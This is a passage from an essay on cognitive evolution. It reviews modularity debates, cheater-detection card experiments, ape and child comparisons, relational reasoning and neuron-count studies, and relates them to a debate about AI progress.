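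The looser claim is easier to defend, but it does less to explain how humans came to differ from chimpanzees. Barrett and Kurzban's definition covers working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds during almost any task. It even covers the ability to draw conclusions from if-then statements, since that ability works only on if-then statements. A heart is specialised for pumping blood, but a stronger heart helps with running, climbing and fighting. Similarly, a better working memory would improve a module in the looser sense, and it would also be the general improvement in design that the few-insights view requires. If "module" means this, both views could be true of the same mind.

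### The card experiments

The best-known evidence for a specialised mechanism in human reasoning concerns social exchange, in which one person gives a benefit on condition that the other meets a requirement. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) say they chose it as a test case partly because exchange is central to all human economic activity. They proposed that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, who take the benefit without meeting the requirement.

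To test this, Cosmides adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason had devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show X, K, 5 and 8. People are told that if a card has an X on one side, it has a 5 on the other, and are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether any card breaks this rule. The answer is the X and the 8, because the K and the 5 can't break the rule whatever is on their backs. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right, and many choose the X and the 5.

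In Cosmides's 1989 version, the cards describe men in an imaginary tribe, and the rule is that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. The story explains that cassava root is a prized aphrodisiac and that only married men have tattoos. The right cards to turn over are the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. Between 65 and 80 per cent of people typically solve such puzzles, even when the rule is this unfamiliar. When the story presents much the same rule as a plain description of who eats what, success falls sharply again, so the strange content can't explain the higher success rate.

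The story can also lead people to an illogical answer. Barrett and Kurzban describe an experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug in which the rule was that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People who imagined themselves as workers tended to check the long-serving employee and the employee with no pension, which is the logical answer. People who imagined themselves as the employer tended to look for employees drawing pensions they hadn't earned. The rule as stated doesn't forbid this, so their answer was illogical, but it was a sensible way to catch a cheat.

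Dan Sperber and Vittorio Girotto argued instead that the puzzle measures how people understand a sentence and has little to do with how they detect cheats. In their account, listeners look for whatever makes a statement worth saying. A rule about cassava root matters because it forbids something, so people think of the forbidden case and work out from it which cards to check. A rule about letters and numbers brings no such case to mind. With Francesco Cara, they wrote puzzles that involved no exchange but made the exception easy to think of. Most people solved one about supposed virgin mothers, which used the rule that if a woman has a child, she has had sex. Sperber and Girotto later added that some versions of the puzzle tell people to look for cheats, so anyone who knows what a cheat is can pick the right cards without a special mechanism.

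In reply, Cosmides, Tooby and their colleagues pointed to a man with brain damage whom Valerie Stone's team described in 2002. He solved 70 per cent of puzzles about safety precautions, such as wearing protective gear for dangerous work, but only 39 per cent of those about social exchange. Both kinds of rule forbid something that matters, so Sperber and Girotto's theory doesn't obviously predict the difference. But he was a single patient, and he may have lost knowledge about social life that he needed to follow the stories.

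The experiments are good evidence that people reason differently about different subjects, but much weaker evidence that natural selection produced a separate mechanism for catching cheats, since people also get a lot of practice at it from early childhood. All the participants were human, so even a clear result would not show whether chimpanzees have the same mechanism.

### How the parts could work together

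Fodor argued that a mind can't consist entirely of narrow modules. Suppose one module deals with triangles and another with squares. Something has to decide which shapes go to which module, and since it must examine both kinds of shape, it is less specialised than either module. The same problem arises at every level, however many modules there are.

Barrett and Kurzban answer that a mind may not need a sorter to assign problems to modules. The enzymes in a cell all float among the same molecules, but each acts only on those that fit it. Light and sound both reach the eyes and the ears, but each organ responds to only one of them. Each module could likewise respond only to the problems that fit it.

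This addresses how modules get their information, but not what happens when several respond at once. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, give the example of deciding whether to cooperate with someone, which might depend on almost anything you know. A fixed order of priority among modules could not anticipate all such decisions. A further module might weigh the others' results and choose an action, but it would in effect be a general reasoner. It would also face the same explosion of possibilities that modules were supposed to prevent.

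Tooby experienced this problem halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, when he was terrified of falling but had to keep moving to reach safety. He thought evolution had solved it because selection tests whole bundles of programs together, by how well they guide behaviour. That may explain why a solution exists, but it doesn't explain how the solution works. If coordinating these programs is so difficult, better coordination could plausibly be what changed in our ancestors, and that would be a change in architecture.

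### Whether evolution builds the mechanisms or people learn them

Evolutionary psychologists often start with a problem that our ancestors faced and infer a mechanism for solving it. Woodward and Cowie think this is like reconstructing the life of a fossil bird whose head is missing. Nobody who hadn't seen a woodpecker's reinforced beak and skull would guess that the bird's problem was how to reach insects under bark. We know even less about the minds of our ancestors, so it is hard to say what problems they faced.

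Even a complete list of problems would not give us the number of mechanisms. Feathers first evolved for warmth and later served for flight and display, so one structure can do several jobs. Judging depth feels like one job but uses several partly separate mechanisms in the brain. Woodward and Cowie add that the climate and social life of early humans were probably unstable, which would have favoured flexible learning over fixed solutions. They raise a serious objection to counting evolutionary improvements by counting ancestral problems.

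Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, contrasts modules with a design in which general reasoning machinery draws on specialised, inborn knowledge. A person could then be wary of snakes without a separate device for reasoning about them. The arguments about what a learner needs to know in advance support both designs equally well. In terms of the AI dispute, evolution might have supplied much specialised content to a fairly general architecture.

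The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes that culture builds many of the specialised mechanisms. According to Barrett and colleagues, she argues that infants who seem to understand what others are thinking may be relying only on general processes, such as shifts of attention. She also suggests that the skills people use to learn from one another may themselves be learned from other people.

Reading shows that culture can have this effect. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so reading is not an evolved module. Yet it resembles one, because practised readers recognise words quickly and can't help doing so, and one particular patch of their brains responds strongly to print. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that the inborn part of the human difference is modest. It includes a more tolerant temperament, babies' strong interest in faces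 and voices, and greater powers of general learning. On this account, small genetic changes made it possible for culture to build the specialised mechanisms, which is close to the threshold view. Reading is a rather favourable example for this account, though, because children need years of teaching to learn it, while they pick up speech and the habit of following another person's gaze with hardly any.

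The programmer Jacob Cannell goes further in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), where he argues that people learn all their significant mental procedures. On his account, only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits are inborn. His main evidence comes from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the kind of organisation found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, and they process the clicks mainly in areas that sighted people use for vision. Woodward and Cowie give similar examples, including blind people who use visual areas to read Braille.

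These cases show that experience strongly influences what a piece of cortex does. But they mostly concern the senses, and parts of the brain beneath the cortex may still contain many inborn mechanisms. Cannell acknowledges that specialised areas appear in nearly the same places in everyone, which seems to favour evolved modules. He has to explain this by saying that the inborn layout sends similar information to the same places in each brain, so those places learn similar things.

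### Whether the dispute is a confusion

David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the two sides mostly misunderstood each other because they were describing the mind at different levels. A psychologist can describe a mind as a person who believes and decides things, as a set of mechanisms that process information, or as a network of cells. By Egeland's account, Pietraszewski and Wertz think critics have Fodor's sealed modules in mind, and that these make sense only if there is a central self for the modules to be sealed off from. They say evolutionary psychologists are describing mechanisms and their functions. At that level, massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic", because natural selection is the only known process that builds complex mechanisms with functions.

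Egeland replies that many people on both sides instead use "module" to mean a mechanism that deals with a narrow range of information. Natural selection must have built the mind's evolved mechanisms, but that doesn't show that all of them are narrow. He cites a related objection by Daniel Nettle and Thom Scott-Phillips (2023), that we shouldn't expect the brain to have separate mechanisms for helping relatives and exchanging favours just because biologists have a separate theory for each.

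This reply is convincing, and it leaves the question to be settled by experiments. Egeland suggests checking whether people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as they would if they relied on a shared general ability. They do, which is some evidence against many independent intelligences. But good health or schooling could produce the same pattern by improving many separate mechanisms at once. The test also compares people with each other, and what makes one person better at puzzles than another may have little to do with what separates people from chimpanzees.

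### From a modular mind to the human difference

Even if massive modularity is true, it doesn't follow that humans differ from chimpanzees by having many new modules. Researchers have proposed modules for recognising faces, detecting relatives, judging numbers, finding one's way, and feeling fear, disgust and jealousy. Other apes also have to find their way, recognise relatives and avoid spoiled food, so they probably have versions of most of these. If humans have 1,000 modules, chimpanzees might have 995 or 600. Both species would have massively modular minds in either case, but only the larger difference would give much support to the many-small-gains view. That support depends on how many modules humans have that chimpanzees lack, and how much those modules contribute.

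The same reasoning applies to Cannell's view. If ferret cortex can learn new jobs, a flexible cortex alone can't explain why people do physics and ferrets don't. Cannell would have to attribute the difference to something else, such as the amount of cortex, the length of childhood or the knowledge available to learn from.

Cosmides and Tooby address the difference between humans and chimpanzees in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A bison recognises good grass by rules that its whole species shares, whereas a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa tips his arrows with a poison from the larvae of one local beetle. No mechanism could have evolved for that combination of beetles and arrows.

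Leda Cosmides and John Tooby offer two explanations for how people came to improvise so well. One is that humans have more specialised mechanisms than other animals. They take this idea from the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who thought people were more flexible because they had more instincts. The other is a "scope syntax", a system that tracks where and when a piece of information holds. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here but false, and deadly to believe, three miles away. The same system lets people reason about things that haven't happened. A parent can imagine a baby being hurt by a knife at the edge of the counter, and move the knife, without believing that the baby is already hurt.

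The first of these explanations fits the many-small-gains view, but the second is harder to classify. Cosmides and Tooby think a scope syntax involves many interlocking innovations, which could have evolved one at a time. But it is also part of the mind's architecture, because it governs how information moves around the whole mind, and it could make every older mechanism more useful. Suppose a mind has 100 mechanisms that can't exchange information, so that a new one adds only one ability. If any two could work together, the original 100 would form 4,950 pairs. Even if only one pair in 20 was useful, the mind would gain about 250 abilities without any new mechanisms, and adding one more mechanism would create another 100 pairs. A modular mind could therefore have made a large and fairly general gain from a change in how its parts worked together.

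Yudkowsky argues that the human and chimpanzee lineages split too recently for much complex new machinery to evolve. This also counts against a large number of new modules, though not against many adjustments to old ones. Language is the strongest candidate for a specialised ability that only humans have, and even that may depend on many older parts. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody can yet fully explain how improvisational intelligence could have evolved or what parts it needs.

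## Experiments comparing apes with children

The most direct way to compare human and chimpanzee minds is to give both species the same problems. Researchers often compare apes with young children, because school, writing and arithmetic have had little time to change how the children think.

The three views of the gap predict different results. If a few general improvements explain the human advantage, children should beat apes at nearly everything. If many specialised ones explain it, children should lead on some tasks and be level or behind on others. On the threshold view, a child working alone should be only slightly ahead, and the lead should grow when the child has someone to copy or learn from. These predictions are loose, because one deep ability might help only with certain tasks or take years to develop.

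### Sixteen tasks for toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children on 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. On average, the chimpanzees were ten years old and the orangutans six. The children were two and a half and had been talking for about a year.

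The experiment tested two competing explanations of human intelligence. One is that a larger brain improves memory, learning and planning in general, so children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. The other, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that children have special skills for learning from other people and use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. If so, children this young should be much better than apes at dealing with people but roughly equal to them at dealing with objects.

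The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Tracking a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Tracking a reward that changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choosing the larger quantity | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Choosing the larger quantity after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
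| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Finding a reward from the shape of its cover | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Average for physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding hints about a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
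| Gesturing in a way that suits where the other person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Average for social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The averages fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis very well, but two tasks strongly affect them. Learning by watching makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 points to about 20. The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without that task, the children would be about five points ahead. So the children were furthest ahead in learning from others, as the threshold view predicts, but they may also have had a small lead in reasoning about objects.

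Lucky guesses also made the species look more alike, mainly on the physical tasks, because participants could guess the answer in 90 per cent of those and only a third of the social ones. If a reward is under one of two cups, someone who knows where it is on 20 per cent of trials and guesses on the rest will score 60 per cent on average. Someone who knows on 70 per cent of trials will score 85 per cent. Their scores differ by only 25 points, although their knowledge differs by 50.

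The chimpanzees were also much older than the children. Children's reasoning about objects improves greatly after the age of two and a half. Herrmann and colleagues attribute children's later abilities largely to culture, but some of the improvement may come from the slow growth of the human brain, and a test at a single age can't separate the two causes.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a single ability to reason about hidden causes might instead explain why the children did better with both objects and people. The children were better than chimpanzees at inferring causes they couldn't see, such as a reward rattling inside a cup, and other people's intentions are also hidden causes. This explanation would fit the few-insights view.

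According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since given all or part of this battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot. Some of the results cast doubt on how well it measures intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes, although their brains are much smaller. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. If the physical tasks can't distinguish apes from monkeys, a tie between apes and children on those tasks is weak evidence of similar general ability.

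Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs have no cumulative culture, so being good at reading people isn't enough to produce it.

### Upbringing and human testers

The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2019) that experiments like this confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing. In their early years, Western children play games with adults, who also point at things and name them. Captive apes get much less of this, and researchers often test them under different conditions from the children. In Herrmann's experiment, for example, each child had a parent in the room, while many of the apes faced the tester through a mesh panel. A gap in social skills could come from any of these differences.

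R. Allen Gardner raised similar objections in a commentary on *Darwin's mistake*, by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008). He also pointed out that the testers sat in full view and might have given hints without knowing it. Basso, a chimpanzee at the Frankfurt zoo, seemed to do arithmetic with numbered cards because she picked whichever card her trainer looked at. He did not know he was helping her. Hints are unlikely to explain most of Herrmann's result, though. They would have helped most on the physical tasks, where participants usually chose between hiding places, and on those tasks the children did only as well as the chimpanzees.

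Herrmann and colleagues checked whether the apes were nervous. The apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness was not linked to their social scores. This is good evidence that nerves don't explain the apes' results, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the different experiences the apes and children had in the years before the test.

Gardner and his wife Beatrix tried to give several chimpanzees a more human childhood by raising them in homelike conditions and using sign language with them in everyday life. The chimpanzees' vocabulary and phrases kept growing throughout the five-year project, more slowly than children's but in patterns that Gardner considered comparable. This suggests that upbringing matters a great deal, but that a substantial gap between chimpanzees and children remains.

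The opposite experiment, raising a child without any culture, would be unethical, so nobody can directly test how such a child would turn out. Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, and Hannes Rakoczy guessed in 2003 that a child who somehow survived alone on a desert island would grow up with mental skills not very different from those of other apes. Hanson has said much the same, and it is a central claim of the threshold view.

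### Why some chimpanzees do better than others

Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2014 that, among 99 captive chimpanzees, those who did well on some tasks of this kind tended to do well on others. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call a general factor. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees* describes the tests, which covered nine physical tasks and four social ones. By comparing relatives, Hopkins's team estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in overall scores. Chimpanzees raised by people did no better than those raised by their mothers. This counts slightly against the concern about upbringing, although a nursery in a research centre is not much like a family home.

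If humans and chimpanzees both have a general factor, their common ancestor probably had one too. Natural selection could then have raised general ability gradually by favouring many existing variants, without a new design. However, in chimpanzees as in people, good health could produce a general factor even if no single mental ability underlies it. The differences among chimpanzees may also have little to do with what separates them from humans.

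### A puzzle box in three stages

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups could build on their earlier discoveries. Each group had a box with three stages. Sliding a door revealed a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide to the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, while children could win increasingly attractive stickers.

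After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four more had reached the second. The capuchins had 53 hours, and just two reached the second stage. The children, aged three or four, had only two and a half hours, but 15 of 35 reached the third stage. In a separate experiment, chimpanzees did little better when a trained chimpanzee showed them all three stages.

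Dean and colleagues found no sign that theft of rewards or bullying by high-ranking animals held the chimpanzees back. The children differed from the chimpanzees in how much they helped and copied one another. They gave 23 spoken lessons, such as telling another child which button to push, and 215 times gave away a sticker they had won. The researchers saw no ape or monkey give a lesson or voluntarily hand over food. All the children who reached the third stage had received lessons or gifts or had mostly copied what they saw. Of the eight children who solved nothing, seven had none of this support.

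Dean's experiment doesn't show that the children needed help, although it looks like strong evidence for the threshold view. A child who spends longer near the box may receive more lessons and stickers but also get more practice, and the practice could explain the child's success. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later gave the box to children working alone and found that they could reach the third stage. If a single child can do what groups of chimpanzees almost never manage, more of the gap lies in individual ability than Dean's experiment suggested. But even a child working alone has grown up among doors, buttons and dials, and so has already benefited from culture.

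The primatologist Victoria Horner told Discover (*Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*) that chimpanzees can imitate but need more time to invent a behaviour and more demonstrations to learn it. A later experiment by van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, supports both points. They put food boxes in the enclosures of two groups in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball inside and let the drawer close. Many tried, but none worked this out in three months.

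The researchers then trained one female from each group. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. Chimpanzees who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner, but individuals varied widely. Rachel worked the box after watching nine successes and went on to do it 926 times, whereas Renate watched 406 and never managed it.

So chimpanzees can learn from one another something they had failed to discover themselves. Unlike the glue-makers' craft in the earlier example, which dwindled, this skill spread quickly, at least while peanuts were available. A lack of social learning therefore can't be the only reason chimpanzees have no science. But a human trainer had supplied the idea, and there was no better solution to find, so the experiment didn't test whether chimpanzees could improve on what they had learned.

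Van Leeuwen and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the chimpanzees copied the actions themselves or only learned which objects to use and where. The difference could matter for more complicated skills. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* describes how people copy one another in fine detail, even when they can't see the reason for an action, while apes watch what a tool does and work out their own way of using it. The apes' approach is sensible for getting peanuts out of a box, but someone who learned a recipe that way might leave out an odd-looking step that removes a poison.

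Learning from others and learning alone may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species in zoos and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. The team expected this because some of the same mental abilities serve both kinds of learning. Selection for culture could therefore have made our ancestors somewhat better at solving problems alone, which makes the threshold view harder to distinguish from a gradual general improvement.

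### Memory for numbers

Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat people at a memory test. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He succeeded about 79 per cent of the time, and none of the nine people tested came close. Many took this as evidence that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans.

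But Ayumu had practised over many sessions, and the people he was compared with had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched him after practising. As Collins (2024) recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who outperformed him. These samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that the original comparison was unfair.

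In a 2022 review that Collins also describes, Dwight Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, fewer than human adults. They also question whether Ayumu's task measures working memory at all. If the estimate is right, chimpanzees have less memory than Cantlon and Piantadosi's computer model needs to discover patterns.

Estimates like this are easy to get wrong. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees made more mistakes as the number of numerals grew, even when the numerals stayed visible, so part of their difficulty was in ordering the numbers rather than remembering them. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* adds that earlier studies of memory for sequences compared animals only with human adults, who have spent years counting and reading.

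### Reasoning about relations

Hanson suggested that a discovery such as abstraction might change his mind, and Penn and colleagues propose an ability of this kind. They accept that animals can recognise relations they perceive, such as one baboon's dominance over another, but argue that only people can reason about relations between relations.

Even preschool children can grasp that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds look nothing like dogs. This requires them to separate the role of "home" from the particular object that fills it. Penn and colleagues think people use the same ability to follow grammar, explain events by invisible forces and understand what others believe.

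Much of the argument concerns a matching test. An animal that sees the pair AA should choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF should choose GH over JJ. Animals from apes to pigeons have passed versions of this test, and according to *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees*, bees have passed matching tests too. But an animal could succeed by noticing how varied each pair looks, without any concept of "same" or "different".

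Entropy is a standard measure of variety. For *n* different icons it is log₂ *n* bits, so 16 different icons have an entropy of 4, two different icons have 1, and identical icons have 0. Joël Fagot's team taught two baboons and two people to match sets of 16 icons, then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognised identical icons but could only guess when the icons differed. We would expect this if the baboons were judging variety, since an entropy of 1 is harder to tell from 0 than 4 is. The result is good evidence about how these two baboons solved the task, though other animals may solve it differently.

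Penn and colleagues think many abilities share a single "supermodule" for this kind of reasoning, because it is unlikely to have evolved separately for each. If they are right, this supermodule is the best candidate so far for the deep, general improvement that the few-insights view requires. But they also say it was not enough on its own, since language and other human abilities have specialised parts of their own. And they accept that it evolved largely in small steps, so there might still be a great many genetic changes behind it.

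Some critics thought the proposal renamed the gap without explaining it. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared it to the explanation given by Molière's doctor, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive property". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that it didn't explain why other animals lack the ability. This is a fair complaint about the theory of how the human mind evolved, but it matters less to the dispute about AI, where the main issue is whether one ability accounts for so much of the gap.

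Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agreed that people are exceptionally good at reasoning about relations but attributed much of this ability to language. Of five chimpanzees in one matching experiment, the four trained in symbols passed and the other did not. Three-year-old children choose at random in the same kind of test, but do much better when they hear a label such as "double". On this account, a fairly small inborn difference grows large through learning, as the threshold view would predict.

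Language seems to help people learn to reason about relations, but this reasoning doesn't depend entirely on it. Three orangutans and a gorilla have passed a similar test with no training in symbols, and some people with dementia lose the ability to combine relations while their language remains largely normal.

Other critics considered the role of external tools. The psychologist Louise Barrett suggested that people can mentally picture a Venn diagram only because they have first seen or drawn one. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether external symbols had produced the gap between humans and other animals. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought that once researchers know which early experiences help children develop relational thought, they might be able to improve it in animals by giving them the right early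 experiences.

### Newer evidence on reasoning and communication

Chimpanzees have since done well on some harder tests of reasoning. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in 2025 that chimpanzees looking for food in one of two boxes changed their choice when new evidence was stronger than what they had first seen or heard, and tended to keep it when the new evidence was weaker. They also changed their minds after discovering that their original evidence was misleading. This seems to require some understanding of how evidence supports a conclusion, which is close to the abilities Penn and colleagues say animals lack. But the experiments only involved finding food in boxes, so they don't show that a chimpanzee could apply the same reasoning to a very different problem.

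Jan Engelmann's team reported in 2023 that chimpanzees were more likely to protect two pieces of food when they couldn't tell which one a human rival would try to take. The team thought the chimpanzees might be representing two possible futures that couldn't both happen. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, replied that there are simpler explanations. For example, a chimpanzee that guarded any food that seemed at risk would behave in much the same way.

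Research on communication has also narrowed the gap in some respects. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues analyzed about 700 recordings of wild bonobos, along with detailed notes on what was happening each time, and reported in 2025 that bonobos combine calls in several ways. In some combinations, one call appeared to modify the meaning of the other, much as "fake" does in "fake diamond". Until then, only humans had seemed to do this so extensively. The finding suggests that our ancestors could have built language partly from abilities they already had, though combining two calls is still very far from forming sentences that can contain other sentences.

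Old film also shows two chimpanzees saying "mama", and *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech* reports that human listeners recognised the syllables. This makes it less likely that apes lack speech simply because they can't control their mouths, though nobody knows how the two animals learned the word. People use word order to work out what an unclear word means, but *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* reports no evidence that Kanzi, the bonobo from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, used order in a similar way with ambiguous images, despite all his language training.

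### Whether a bigger brain would have been enough

Penn and colleagues concluded that a brain was unlikely to gain the ability to reason about relations merely by growing or having more capacity. They drew on LISA, a computer model that one of them, Holyoak, had helped to build. LISA solves analogies by keeping track of which object fills which role. To do this it needed an extra system on top of a simpler network, and making this work was difficult. Penn and colleagues expected researchers to find other differences between human and ape brains, perhaps in how groups of cells at the front of the brain fire in time with one another.

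Later work by Holyoak himself weakens this argument. In 2023, he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat college students on many analogy problems, although its developers had not built in a special system for roles and relations. A large general network can therefore acquire much of this ability through training. But GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of analogies, and our ancestors had to develop the ability without such writing.

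## Brain size against brain structure

Whether a bigger brain could have caused the gap between humans and chimpanzees depends partly on how much bigger it is. Vinding says the human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky says four times. Both figures are defensible because the ratio depends on which brains are compared and what is measured. But both are probably too high for the number of neurons in the cortex.

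### Volumes and neuron counts

*Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) measured the cortex in scans of 60 people and 29 chimpanzees. It distinguished grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons, from white matter, which is mostly fibres connecting distant areas. The table combines the paper's averages with brain weights and neuron counts from other research.

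| Measure | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the brain | 1,509 g | about 400 g | 3.8 |
| Grey matter of the cortex | 512 cm³ | 134 cm³ | 3.8 |
| White matter under the cortex | 443 cm³ | 119 cm³ | 3.7 |
| Surface area of the cortex | 1,843 cm² | 599 cm² | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 7.4 billion | 2.2 |

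The human weight is an average of only four brains, all from men. Five women's brains in a later study averaged 1,291 g, which would make the ratio 3.2. The scans may also slightly exaggerate the difference, because all the chimpanzees were female and half the people were male.

The neuron counts for chimpanzees are less certain than the volumes. The figure of 28 billion, from Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), is a prediction from brain size. The figure for the cortex comes from a single animal. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) estimated 3.7 billion neurons in one half of its cortex, and the table doubles this. Human counts vary too. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies of the human cortex found averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. People might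 therefore have 1.4 to 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as this chimpanzee.

### How to count neurons

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, recalls asking senior neuroscientists where the usual figure of 100 billion neurons in the human brain came from. None of them could name a source.

Her own method turns the brain into soup. She breaks up the tissue so that the cells burst but their nuclei survive, which she compares in Scientific American to freeing the pits from peaches. She mixes the nuclei evenly into a known volume of liquid, stains the ones from neurons, and counts a small sample under a microscope. Each neuron has one nucleus, so if a piece of brain makes 200 millilitres of soup and a thousandth of a millilitre contains 100 neuron nuclei, the piece had about 20 million neurons.

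The method seems to work. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) tried two versions of it on one half of a chimpanzee's visual cortex and counted cells in thin slices of the other half. All three methods gave similar results.

The larger problem is that researchers have counted the neurons in so few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion rests on the four men's brains, which had between 79 and 95 billion neurons. The five women's brains had only 62 to 72 billion. The women were older on average and their brains were lighter, but among the five, heavier brains did not have more neurons. Goriely concludes that the average could be from 61 to 99 billion.

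### The scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel's main finding is that brain weight increases less with added neurons in primates than in rodents. In the primates her team had studied, brain weight *M* grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons *N*, with *M* ∝ *N*^1.056. A primate with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 11 times as heavy. In rodents the exponent is 1.55, because their neurons get larger as they become more numerous, and the same increase makes the brain 35 times as heavy.

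She had worked out the primate rule without human data, so she could test whether people fit it. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5 kg brain, and the human count is 86 billion, or 92 per cent of that. A rodent brain of the same size would have only 12 billion. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size.

The lower count from the women's brains doesn't overturn this. Those brains averaged 67 billion neurons, 17 per cent fewer than the roughly 81 billion the rule predicts for a brain of 1,291 g. That gap is small compared with the sevenfold difference between primates and rodents.

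The rule fits the parts of the brain less well than the whole. It predicts 25 billion neurons in the human cortex, but people have about 16 billion. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to thinking, so the total depends mostly on the cerebellum. The human cortex is large, but it doesn't have an unusual number of neurons for its size.

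This result also challenges an older claim that people are exceptional because their brains are so large for their bodies. The human brain is about three times the size expected for a monkey or ape of our weight. Herculano-Houzel thinks the great apes' unusually large bodies distort this comparison. Capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their body size than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on tests of mental ability.

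If more neurons were enough to produce human intelligence, the genetic change could have been fairly simple. One extra round of division among the cells that produce neurons in the embryo would roughly double the number of neurons. But more neurons need more energy, about 6 kilocalories a day per billion in humans and other species alike. Humans have 58 billion more neurons than chimpanzees, and these would use about 350 kilocalories a day. Our ancestors' brains probably would not have grown so much unless the extra neurons were useful. Yudkowsky's argument about returns on brain tissue starts from the same point.

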